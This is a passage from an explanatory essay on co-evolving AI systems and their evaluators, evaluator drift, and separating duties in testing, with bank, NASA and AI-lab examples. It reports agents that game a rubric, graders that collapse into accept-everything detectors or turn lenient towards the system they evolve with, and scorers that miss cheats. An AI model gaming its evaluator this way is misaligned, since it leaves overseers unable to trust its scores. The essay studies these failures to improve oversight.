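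A changing system also gives the evaluator more to learn from. In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions of two agents, a solver that answers financial questions and a grader that scores the answers. They measured how often the grader preferred the same answer as the benchmark's own evaluator. Training the grader alone raised this agreement from 67.9% to just 68.8%. It reached 75.0% when both agents learned, probably because the solver kept making new kinds of mistakes.

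Co-evolution can also work on tasks that have no test. No program can reliably mark a proof written in ordinary prose, but people have graded many such proofs, and a developer can check an AI grader against their marks. The loop can then use that grader to score new proofs that nobody has read.

### How co-evolution goes wrong

If a loop keeps any change that raises the score, the easiest "improvement" to find is an evaluator that accepts everything. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards that tied their learned metric to trusted examples, and it similarly collapsed into what they call a "vacuous detector". Leniency is harder to catch when the evaluator stays strict on old examples and becomes lenient only towards the current system's work.

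Two other failures are familiar from evolutionary computation, which improves programs by variation and selection. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 1990 work by W. Daniel Hillis, in which sorting programs evolved against test cases that evolved to make them fail. One failure is that such pairs can cycle. Suppose a reviewer penalizes long papers, and the writer responds by leaving out details. The next reviewer penalizes missing details, so the papers grow long again, and the reviewer after that penalizes length. The writer keeps doing better against the current reviewer, but the papers return to where they started.

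Scores from earlier reviewers can reveal the cycle when the current reviewer's scores can't. Zong and colleagues recommend testing against past versions. They also describe AlphaStar, an AI that plays a strategy game and trained against its past versions so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them.

The evaluator or the system can also get so far ahead of the other that every comparison has the same result. A reviewer that rejects every candidate is as useless to the search as one that accepts them all. Even a routine upgrade can have this effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a judge switched from one version of Mistral-Small to the next gave 93% of proposals the same score. The switch also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

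### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps an archive of candidate workspaces. Each workspace contains agents that do the tasks, evaluators that score them, and an agent that edits all of this code. Only the programs that run the search and calculate the scores are off limits. The system updates its evaluators as follows:

1. For a period called an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent.
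2. During the epoch, the search also produces altered evaluators, called challengers, and tests them on an anchor.
3. At the checkpoint that ends the epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the rankings. Scores from fixed tests remain.
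5. The next checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last.

The anchor is 100 papers with known accept or reject decisions for paper reviewers, and 100 proofs with human grades for proof graders. The editing agent sees results only from separate training examples, and the researchers keep a third set for the final report.

The cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound:

lower bound = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number wrong)

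If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test, the evaluator's true accuracy is above this bound with 95% probability. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 examples right has a bound of about 0.53. One that got 70 of 100 right has a bound of about 0.62, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy.

This rule protects against lucky results only on short tests. If both evaluators have judged the same 100 examples, a challenger with 71 correct answers replaces an evaluator with 70, even though Iacob and colleagues say that a challenger takes over only when they are fairly sure it is better. If 100 challengers each had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated mistakes, the best would score about 90% on those examples by luck. Comparing the evaluators item by item, as SAGE does, would be stricter.

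Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy one replacement can lose. Let Q be an evaluator's exact accuracy on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of Q. Then choosing the highest estimate guarantees that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 3 points and the current evaluator's accuracy is 85%. Its estimated accuracy could be as low as 82%. A challenger with an accuracy just above 79% could have an estimate just above 82% and replace it, lowering accuracy by almost 6 points. Each later replacement could lower it by as much again. If the system instead compares exact scores on the whole anchor, η is zero and every replacement must raise Q. In both cases the guarantee covers only the anchor's examples, so accuracy on the system's new outputs could still fall.

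### What it costs to delete old scores

Deleting the old scores let a new evaluator change the direction of the search. In a control run that kept them, the rankings before and after the evaluator was replaced correlated at 0.90 or higher, so the new evaluator had little effect. With deletion, the rankings changed permanently, though the best line of agents survived.

The price is that the search has to repeat some evaluations. Let B be the total number of evaluations and ρ the ratio between one checkpoint and the next. If the system re-scored every old record at every checkpoint, the total would be at most

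ρB / (ρ − 1)

With ρ = 2, this is 2B. The paper and proof runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so the limit was 24,576. Checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations would require 16,383. A checkpoint after every evaluation would require about B²/2, or 75 million. The actual computation is lower still, because the system re-scores an old agent only if the search returns to it, and it can reuse the agent's saved outputs.

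The formula leaves out one drawback of widening the intervals. After the checkpoint at 8,192, a single evaluator guides the last third of the search, so the agents have thousands of evaluations in which to exploit any flaw in it.

### Results on code and proofs

On the DeepSWE software tasks, Iacob and colleagues already had reliable tests for the code, and they added an AI code reviewer that evolved along with the coding agent. The final agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The researchers ran each search only once, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

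There is also little evidence that the reviewer's verdicts caused the gain. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times and found the winning agent after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all the code it reviewed, whether or not it passed the tests, so those verdicts could hardly have guided the search. Work on the reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both roles or code they shared.

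The last reviewer was better at distinguishing patches that passed the tests from those that failed, but it was also much harsher. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed and 47% of those that passed. The earlier reviewer had accepted 85% and 89%, respectively.

The result for mathematical proofs is narrower. Three AI graders scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems, each out of 7. The co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system and 3.73 for the prover from a fixed-evaluator search. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4.

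One of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader's marks, the prover scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08, so the prover no longer led. That grader gave the prover about 4.9 on average and full marks on 60% of the problems, while the other two gave it full marks on 40% and 45%. All three gave the hand-built system full marks on 55%.

This grader agreed most closely with human marks on the test set, so it may have recognized good work that the others missed. It may also have begun to grade the system it learned alongside leniently. Human marks for the new proofs could settle the question, but the researchers did not collect any.

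### The reviewer that was too kind to AI papers

The lead in paper writing is larger. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-evaluator writer | Papers accepted, best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's standard reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
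| Reviewer from the co-evolved search | 10% | 31% |
| Average of all four | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without the co-evolved reviewer | 25.7% | 43.7% |

The co-evolved writer's papers did 1.86 times as well as its rival's when the full panel judged them, and 1.70 times as well without the system's own reviewer. But that writer had used about five times as much search. Another co-evolved writer, found with about as much search as the rival, still did 1.64 times as well without that reviewer. Unlike the lead in proofs, this lead does not depend on the system marking its own work. However, no human expert read the papers, so the writers may have become better at science or only better at persuading AI reviewers.

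The third reviewer in the table was clearly too generous, or the AI papers were unusually good. It accepted 45% of human papers but between 64% and 86% of the AI writers' papers, which is 1.42 to 1.91 times the human rate. Iacob and colleagues used an epoch boundary to correct this tendency in their own reviewers. When a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI papers that the old one had accepted. It then scored later challengers partly on how many of these papers they rejected:

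score = ½ × (share of good human papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of poor human papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of collected AI papers rejected)

Here "good" and "poor" refer to the known decisions on the human papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the co-evolved writers' papers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, down from 84% before the correction. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search scored 88%.

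Good human papers accounted for most of the loss. The test set had 50 good papers and 50 poor ones, so the published rates imply that the corrected reviewer accepted 31 of the good papers, down from 38, and one of the poor papers, down from four.

Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The method counts each of the old reviewer's acceptances of an AI paper as a mistake. If the AI writer started producing excellent papers, a reviewer would score higher by rejecting them.

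Iacob and colleagues also used the method on DeepSWE, where test results suggest what the method might reward. One early code reviewer had accepted about 195 patches that passed the tests and 26 that failed. If the collection included all these patches, challengers earned most of their extra credit by rejecting correct code. That might explain why the last reviewer rejected so many good patches. A developer could avoid this by having people or tests label the collected outputs first.

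The system also rebuilds the collection at each replacement, using only what the latest reviewer accepted. A later reviewer could therefore repeat an error that an earlier one had corrected. Keeping a sample from every past collection would guard against this with little extra work.

### Other ways to use trusted examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* needs far fewer labels. Its metric combines small detectors that each detect one kind of fault, so people can read what it checks. Zhang and colleagues evolve the combination to agree with ten trusted examples and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs, then audit it on a held-out set of trusted examples. The agent's skills evolve alongside the metric.

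With the learned metric, the agent's gains on held-out programming, database query and report-writing tasks were 88% to 110% of those from the same procedure using correct answers or, for reports, the best available rubric. A figure above 100% could mean that the metric guided the agent better than the answers or rubric did, or just that its run was luckier.

Ten examples are very few for choosing between metrics. Even for a metric that gets all ten right, the lower bound on accuracy that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses is only 76%. This makes the unread audit set and a judge outside the loop very important. In the report task, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. Afterwards, another judge preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it made a choice.

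DUET, published three months later, updates the grader in odd-numbered rounds and the solver in even-numbered ones, without reference answers. It uses a trusted, labelled validation set mainly to pick the best finished version of each, and also to decide when to stop. Unlike the Red Queen Gödel Machine, DUET can use an altered grader in the next round even if that grader does worse on the labelled set. Its main protection during the run is that it updates only one of the two at a time. Updating both in every round lowered the grader's agreement on the financial questions from 75.0% to 70.1%.

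Gao and colleagues emphasize that their solver beat two earlier methods even when those methods used the benchmark's own evaluator. A fairer test of co-evolution is to run DUET itself with that evaluator held fixed.

| Benchmark | Solver with a co-evolved grader | Solver with the benchmark's fixed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Customer service | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Office spreadsheets (GDPval) | 52.2 | 54.9 |
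| Spreadsheet editing | 84.7 | 84.7 |

With three runs per result, these differences are too small to show that either is better. The learned grader roughly matched a good evaluator, so it is most useful for tasks that don't have one. Better grading may explain only part of the solver's progress. When both agents started with harmful instructions, the solver's score rose from 91.1 to 95.8, while the grader's agreement rose only from 68.0% to 68.8%.

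A more cautious design lets the evaluator's advice change but keeps its rule for accepting changes fixed. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) maintain a changing list of criteria that describe an agent's current weaknesses. A criterion becomes inactive when the fault it describes stops appearing, becomes active again if the fault returns, and is retired if it remains uninformative. The criteria suggest what to change in the agent's program, but a change is kept only if the agent's score on separate tasks, measured by a fixed method, improves by more than a set margin.

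With one model, the resulting agent solved an average of 53.7% of held-out tasks across five fields, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. Where a fixed score exists, this design has some of the benefit of a learning evaluator without letting the evaluator's ratings decide what is accepted. The design can't help with proofs or papers that only a learned evaluator can score.

### Separating progress from evaluator drift

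When the system and its evaluator both change, the reported score mixes the system's progress with the evaluator's drift. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of both and re-scoring saved systems with each evaluator. Suppose a system's reported score rises from 60 to 75 over several epochs. The developer runs the old and new systems on the same 400 tasks and scores every output with both the old and new evaluators.

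| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 64 |
| New system | 63 | 75 |

The new evaluator gives the old system 4 points more than the old evaluator does. The old system has not changed, so those 4 points are drift. The old evaluator gives the new system 3 points more than it gives the old system, which is progress by the original standard. Drift and progress together account for 7 of the 15 points. The other 8 appear only when the new evaluator scores the new system.

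Those 8 points could be real progress that the old evaluator couldn't detect, or the new evaluator could have become lenient towards the system it learns alongside. The four scores can't show which. To find out, people could label outputs from both systems without knowing which system produced them or how the evaluators scored them. If they find a gain of about 11 points, the new evaluator is right, and if they find about 3, it has become lenient. With 400 outputs from each system, the standard error of the measured gain is at most 3.5 points, which is usually small enough to tell the two apart.

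Re-scoring can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that DUET used. An announced change to its grading code moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Re-grading four older files changed 77 of 800 results, some up and some down. In one replay, the software left out the simulated user's tools and then graded the agents as if the user had never acted. A developer should therefore check first that the old evaluator still gives the old system its original score.

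Human labels drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on pairs of answers from models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, which would be about 17 points a year. Correcting for the trend on other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points a month. People who label new outputs should therefore also relabel some old ones.

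A full two-by-two comparison is too slow for daily monitoring. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The system can't affect those examples, so if the judge's scores move relative to the human labels, the judge must have changed. When the judge was silently replaced by a different Gemini model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. It correctly identified a switch to stricter instructions in 110 of 120 runs.

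Li's method also limits the total risk of a false alarm, however often the developer checks the scores. The usual practice, repeating a significance test after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. But Li's method detects only changes that affect scores on the fixed examples. If a co-evolved evaluator becomes lenient only towards the new system's style, its scores on older examples may stay the same. The fixed set therefore needs to include some of the system's recent outputs.

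### Who may change the anchor

The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses the same anchor examples at every checkpoint, so its evaluators can overfit them just as agents overfit a test. The anchor also limits what the evaluators can learn. If 10 of its 100 labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 90%, while an evaluator that copies one of the wrong labels but is otherwise perfect scores 91% and replaces it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to the distinctions it already contains.

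Someone therefore has to update the anchor, and the update can decide which evaluator wins even if no existing label changes. Suppose two evaluators are nearly tied on an anchor of 50 good and 50 poor papers. The developer then adds 50 more poor papers, and each evaluator is as accurate on these as on the first 50 poor papers. The evaluator that is better at judging poor papers can now win, because they make up two-thirds of the anchor.

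| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Poor papers rejected, original anchor | 35 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Accuracy, original anchor | 80% | 79% |
| Poor papers rejected, enlarged anchor | 70 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Accuracy, enlarged anchor | 76.7% | 80% |

The lenient evaluator wins on the original anchor and the strict one wins on the enlarged anchor, so enlarging the anchor changes the standard under which the next generation of agents evolves. In terms of the five powers, whoever can replace the anchor can indirectly replace the evaluator. A system with this power could add examples that its preferred evaluator already gets right.

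The system can still help by suggesting examples, such as outputs that the old and new evaluators rate differently. People outside the loop should choose from these and add a random sample of the system's other outputs. They should fix the proportion of good and poor work in advance, and label the examples before seeing either evaluator's ratings.

A change to the anchor should take effect only at a checkpoint. The developer can then score the current evaluator and its challengers on both the old and new anchors and record any case where the winner differs. A separate audit set, not used to train or choose evaluators, can show whether the new winner is a better evaluator or only scores higher on the revised anchor.

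## Dividing the duties inside the developer

The people who update an anchor or repair a test usually work for the company that built the model, and some of them may do better in their careers when its scores rise. Organizations often handle such conflicts through separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one party can both make and approve a change. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who adds a new supplier can't also approve payments to it.

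A team can bias a test without being dishonest, because people look harder for errors when a result disappoints them. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, but the answer key has 20 mistakes. Ten cause correct answers to be marked wrong and ten cause wrong answers to be marked right, so they cancel out and the reported score is an accurate 70%. The team that trained the model checks the answers marked wrong, finds the ten mistakes that lowered the score, and corrects them. Every correction is justified, but the score is now 72% and the model is no better. A reviewer with no stake in the score would be more likely to check the answers marked right as well.

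### Model validation in banks

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. SR 11-7 was the US guidance on checking these models from 2011 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. In terms of the five powers, a reviewer without that standing can read the evaluator but cannot influence what anyone replaces or decides.

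SR 11-7 was firmer about independence, saying that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model and should have no stake in whether it passes. The new guidance warns of conflicting incentives between development and validation groups, but says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organizational structure. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

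Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so it wouldn't apply to a self-improving language-model agent even inside a bank. An AI developer can still copy the method.

The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience but give no figures for the losses that validation has prevented. Validation can also fail, as it did at JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet behind a new risk model had divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the measured volatility. A separate review group had approved the model, and the inquiry concluded that pressure to finish quickly may have made the group more willing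 to overlook flaws.

### Independent verification at NASA

NASA keeps its reviewers further from the project. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), engineers from outside a project examine its most critical software. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it will work in real conditions.

NASA's software handbook lists three kinds of independence for reviewers. Technical independence means that the reviewers form their own view of the software and did not help build it. Managerial independence means that a separate organization decides what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the project does not control the reviewers' budget.

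NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation for the agency's top category of projects and for projects in the next category that carry its most risk-averse classes of payload. Senior managers can add other projects. A project can't grant itself an exception, because *SWE-223* gives the final decision to the agency's head of safety and mission assurance.

| | Bank model validation | NASA IV&V |
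|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The bank chooses, but should manage conflicts between developers and validators | An organization managed separately from the project |
| Budget | No rule about who controls it | Outside the project's control |
| Authority | Enough standing to get a model changed | The head of safety decides whether a project may depart from the requirement |

NASA's rule prevents a project from quietly skipping the check, which is different from giving the reviewers power to stop a launch. An AI developer should decide both whether the model team can skip an evaluation and whether the evaluators can block a release. The evaluators' independence is of little use if the model team can waive an evaluation when a deadline is close.

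The evidence that IV&V works comes largely from NASA. It reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, even though some of its best engineers had worked on both. This is a good reason to bring in fresh reviewers. But the report doesn't show how many of the problems the original engineers would have found with the same tools and extra time, so the benefit of independence itself remains uncertain.

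### Who decides at AI developers

The leading AI developers partly separate testing from release decisions, but senior management makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision.

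Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. On high-stakes issues they would probably ask for comments from inside and outside the company first, but the policy did not require them to. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, also from 2025, describes stricter limits on what developers can see. A team separate from the model's developers runs "assurance evaluations" before release. The developers learn the general findings, but they can't fit the model to the prompts because they don't see them.

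At all three companies the reviewers are employees, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the people who weigh their advice are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Separating the test team from the model team does not remove that conflict. Six companies have promised the White House internal safety teams, and those teams will have the same problem unless they can report to someone other than the executive who wants the release.

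### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research

A developer's conflict of interest also affects how it measures its own self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the measurement scale came from Epoch AI, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

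The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude models did the work and also judged how much of it they had led. Even a fairly accurate judge can be far out on a figure like this. Suppose it recognizes 80% of the tasks that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the others. If the true share is *p*, then

reported share = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

A reported 26% then means a true share of about 23%. If the judge instead recognizes 90% of the tasks Claude led but wrongly credits it with 20% of the others, the true share is about 9%.

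To check the estimate, an outsider would need the full list of tasks, the rating instructions and the version of the judge used each month. The outsider would also need to know how Anthropic weights the tasks, since a week-long experiment and a one-line repair should probably not count equally. People could then rate a random sample of perhaps 400 tasks without seeing the model's ratings. If the judge changed between March and August, part of the rise could be evaluator drift.

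The oversight figures need a different check. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion actions, it blocked at least 21,000, or about one in 47,000. These counts don't show how many harmful actions the screen missed. An outsider could estimate that number by planting actions that the screen should block.

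Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. It called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check this split during its assessment, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

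### When a measurement is close to a threshold

Anthropic's conflict of interest matters most when a result is close to a threshold that would require action. In August 2026 its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a true figure that could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

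METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public wording, which wasn't false, would not have known how close the estimate was.

The company can also choose how to convert one measure into another. When Anthropic assessed its Mythos model, it estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If staff were four times as productive, Anthropic's rule would imply that they needed to be around 40 times as productive to double the rate of progress. The paper's guess is about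 five times.

The choice could decide the outcome. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which is well above five but far below 40. METR gave the polls very little weight, because people can misjudge their own speed and faster individual work does not translate directly into faster progress. Still, a company should set and publish its conversion rule before it collects the data.

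METR's own estimate relied more on benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so an outsider needs each model's scores as well as the final ratio.

### Google DeepMind's capability index

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

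A steady index can hide an acceleration if some of its tests are nearly full. Suppose an index is the average of two benchmarks.

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Second model | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Third model | 94 | 36 | 65 |

The index rises by ten points each time. The gain on the newer benchmark grows from 10 points to 16, but the older benchmark is near its ceiling, and its smaller gain offsets the increase. Google's index may handle such ceilings better than a simple average does. To find out, an outsider would need the list of benchmarks, their weights, the dates when Google added or dropped any, and each model's score on each benchmark.

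Even with a perfect index, explaining why Argon beat the trend would require records of computing power, staffing and AI use over the same period, and ideally experiments that repeat some of the work without AI help. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab's work may have changed since October, or the two statements may use different definitions. The public can't tell which, because its knowledge of the subject comes almost entirely from what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

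A measure that needs no judge would be easier to audit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, published after OpenAI had released its own. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and an ordinary program can calculate it. An outside party could supply new text that the developer has never seen. But loss leaves out everything a model gains from later reinforcement learning, so a company could improve its models quickly without the measure changing. Loss also depends on the text, and companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and the same unit of length.

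### Repairing a broken test during a run

Separation of duties is hardest to maintain when something breaks and people want a quick repair. Suppose an agent has spent 40 rounds improving itself against a 500-item test when an engineer on the improvement team notices that three items reject correct work. The developer could handle the repair as follows:

1. The engineer reports the faulty items and explains what is wrong with them. Anyone can make such a report, including the agent.
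2. The evaluation team suspends the three items for every version, and the run continues on the other 497. This resembles the temporary limits that a bank places on a model it has not yet validated.
3. The evaluation team confirms the faults and writes the corrections. It also checks a random sample of other items, including ones that the current version passes.
4. A reviewer from neither team approves or rejects the corrections without seeing how they would change any version's score.
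5. The evaluation team rescores the starting version, the current version and every version involved in a decision that the corrections could reverse.
6. The manager of the run decides which version to continue from, using the acceptance rule that was already in force.

The team can work out which decisions need rechecking. Correcting one item can change the gap between two versions by up to two, because the candidate may have been the only one to pass it before the correction and the current version the only one to pass it after. Three corrections can therefore change the gap by up to six. If a candidate must pass at least eight more items than the current version, the team has to recheck only the decisions in which the candidate's lead was between 2 and 13. If the developer has saved every version's outputs, it can rescore them without running the agents again.

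A reversed decision may affect everything after it. If the agent wrongly rejected a candidate in round 22, all later versions descend from a weaker one. A later version may still have overtaken the rejected candidate, so the developer doesn't have to discard 18 rounds of work. It can compare the later version with the rejected candidate on the corrected test, confirm the result on fresh items and continue from the better one.

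The record should contain the old and new items, the names of the people who reported, wrote and approved the change, the scores before and after, and every decision that changed. It should also include rejected requests. If the improvement team made 30 requests and all of them would have raised its score, an auditor will want to know who was checking for errors that made the score too high.

| Role | Write | Read | Query | Replace | Decide |
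|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement team and its agents | Suggest items | Practice items only | Practice test freely, hidden test up to a cap | Report faults | Which ideas to try |
| Evaluation team | Items and scoring code | Everything | To check that the test works | Suspend items and draft corrections | Nothing about the system |
| Independent reviewer | Nothing | Everything except the effect of a correction on scores | To reproduce a fault | Approve or reject corrections | Whether a result is valid |
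| Manager of the run | The acceptance rule, before the run | Scores | Nothing | Nothing during the run | Which version to continue from |
| Senior management | Release conditions, before testing | Results and the reviewer's objections | Nothing | Nothing | Whether to release |
| Internal audit | Nothing | All records, afterwards | Samples | Nothing | What to report to the board |

In this arrangement the engineer who notices a fault can't correct it alone, and the manager who wants the run to succeed can't change the rule after seeing the scores. Senior management can still release a model despite the reviewer's objection, but the objection stays on record and the auditors can take it to the board.

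### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of dividing the duties is delay. In the loop that Chen and colleagues ran, each training attempt took about 30 minutes, so waiting a day for approval could take as long as 48 attempts. If only a few items are faulty, suspending them while the run continues avoids most of this delay. If the fault is in the scoring code and affects every item, the run has to stop, because each further round would build on unreliable decisions.

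Separation can also keep the most knowledgeable people away from the test. The researchers who train a system often know best how it fails, and they may be the first to recognize a suspicious score. The Federal Reserve's guidance lets model developers test models, with validation as a further check. Similarly, AI developers can have the improvement team suggest test items and explain odd results, while others decide which items to include.

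Evaluators who know a system less well may also underestimate it. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can affect a result. In a test for a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high. The improvement team should therefore help the evaluators get the best performance from the system, as long as the team doesn't see the hidden items or change the scoring.

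Moving staff between the two teams every year or two would spread this knowledge. But an evaluator who expects to join the model team next year may not want to anger its manager, so someone outside that team should decide promotions and pay.

A company of five people can't fill six roles, but it can still require a second person to approve every change to a test. This part of the arrangement takes the least effort, and it would catch the one-sided corrections in the opening example if the second person also checked some of the passes. It may be enough for a low-stakes tool. The full arrangement makes more sense when a model will help build its successor, because wrongly accepting that model can affect many later versions.

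### Evaluation code written by the developer's AI

Separating the improvement and evaluation teams achieves less if both use the same model to write their code. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and any developer in that position will be tempted to have its model write the scoring programs too. Claude could then misread a specification in the same way for both teams, as in the leap-year example, so having separate staff would not make their evidence independent.

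A person should read every line of the code that turns outputs into scores. This is practical because the scoring code is usually much smaller than the system it scores. The evaluation team can keep it small by letting AI write the surrounding tools, such as those that display results, but not the scoring code itself. The agents that help with evaluation also need their own accounts, with no access to the improvement team's code or conversations.

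Reading alone can miss subtle errors, so the team should also run the scorer on submissions whose correct scores it already knows. These should include honest failures, unusual but correct answers, and deliberate attempts to cheat. If the scorer catches all 20 planted cheats, the developer can be 95% confident that the scorer misses fewer than about 14% of cheats of that kind. If it catches all 60 of 60, the figure falls to about 5%. People or another company's model should write the cheats, because the model that wrote the scorer may leave out the same tricks that its code fails to catch.

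A second scorer can help with the most important tests. People or an unrelated model write it from the same specification, and the team runs both scorers on every submission and examines any disagreement. Each disagreement reveals an error in one of the scorers or an ambiguity in the specification, though both scorers can still make the same mistake and agree.

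## How independent outside evaluators are

If a developer divides the duties among its own staff, it still employs every reviewer. An outside evaluator is an organization that the developer does not own, but it may depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish. Judging how independent an evaluator is requires checking each kind of dependence separately.

| Question | What to find out | How bias can arise without anyone lying |
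|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Fees, free computing, donors and the donors' investments | An evaluator that needs another contract drops a test that tends to produce bad news |
| Who grants access? | Whether the company can withdraw it | The company invites back the lenient evaluators |
| Who controls publication? | What the company can delete, and whether the evaluator may reveal the deletion | Readers see a conclusion without the evidence for or against it |
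| Who hires whom? | Past, present and prospective jobs | Someone hoping for a job gives the company the benefit of the doubt |
| Whose tools? | Who supplied the computing, records and AI models | The evaluator examines only what the company's computing allowance covers |

### Who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. System cards are the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

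The rest of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than a random allocation would be. That standard is easy to exceed, since a few large donors support much of the work in many small fields. Losing one funder could hurt several evaluators at once, but the concentration doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding.

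The 68% figure is also limited because it gives every evaluation equal weight. A developer that ran 50 short tests itself and hired one outside team for a month-long investigation would appear 98% internal. The map omits outside tests that no system card cites, and it can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

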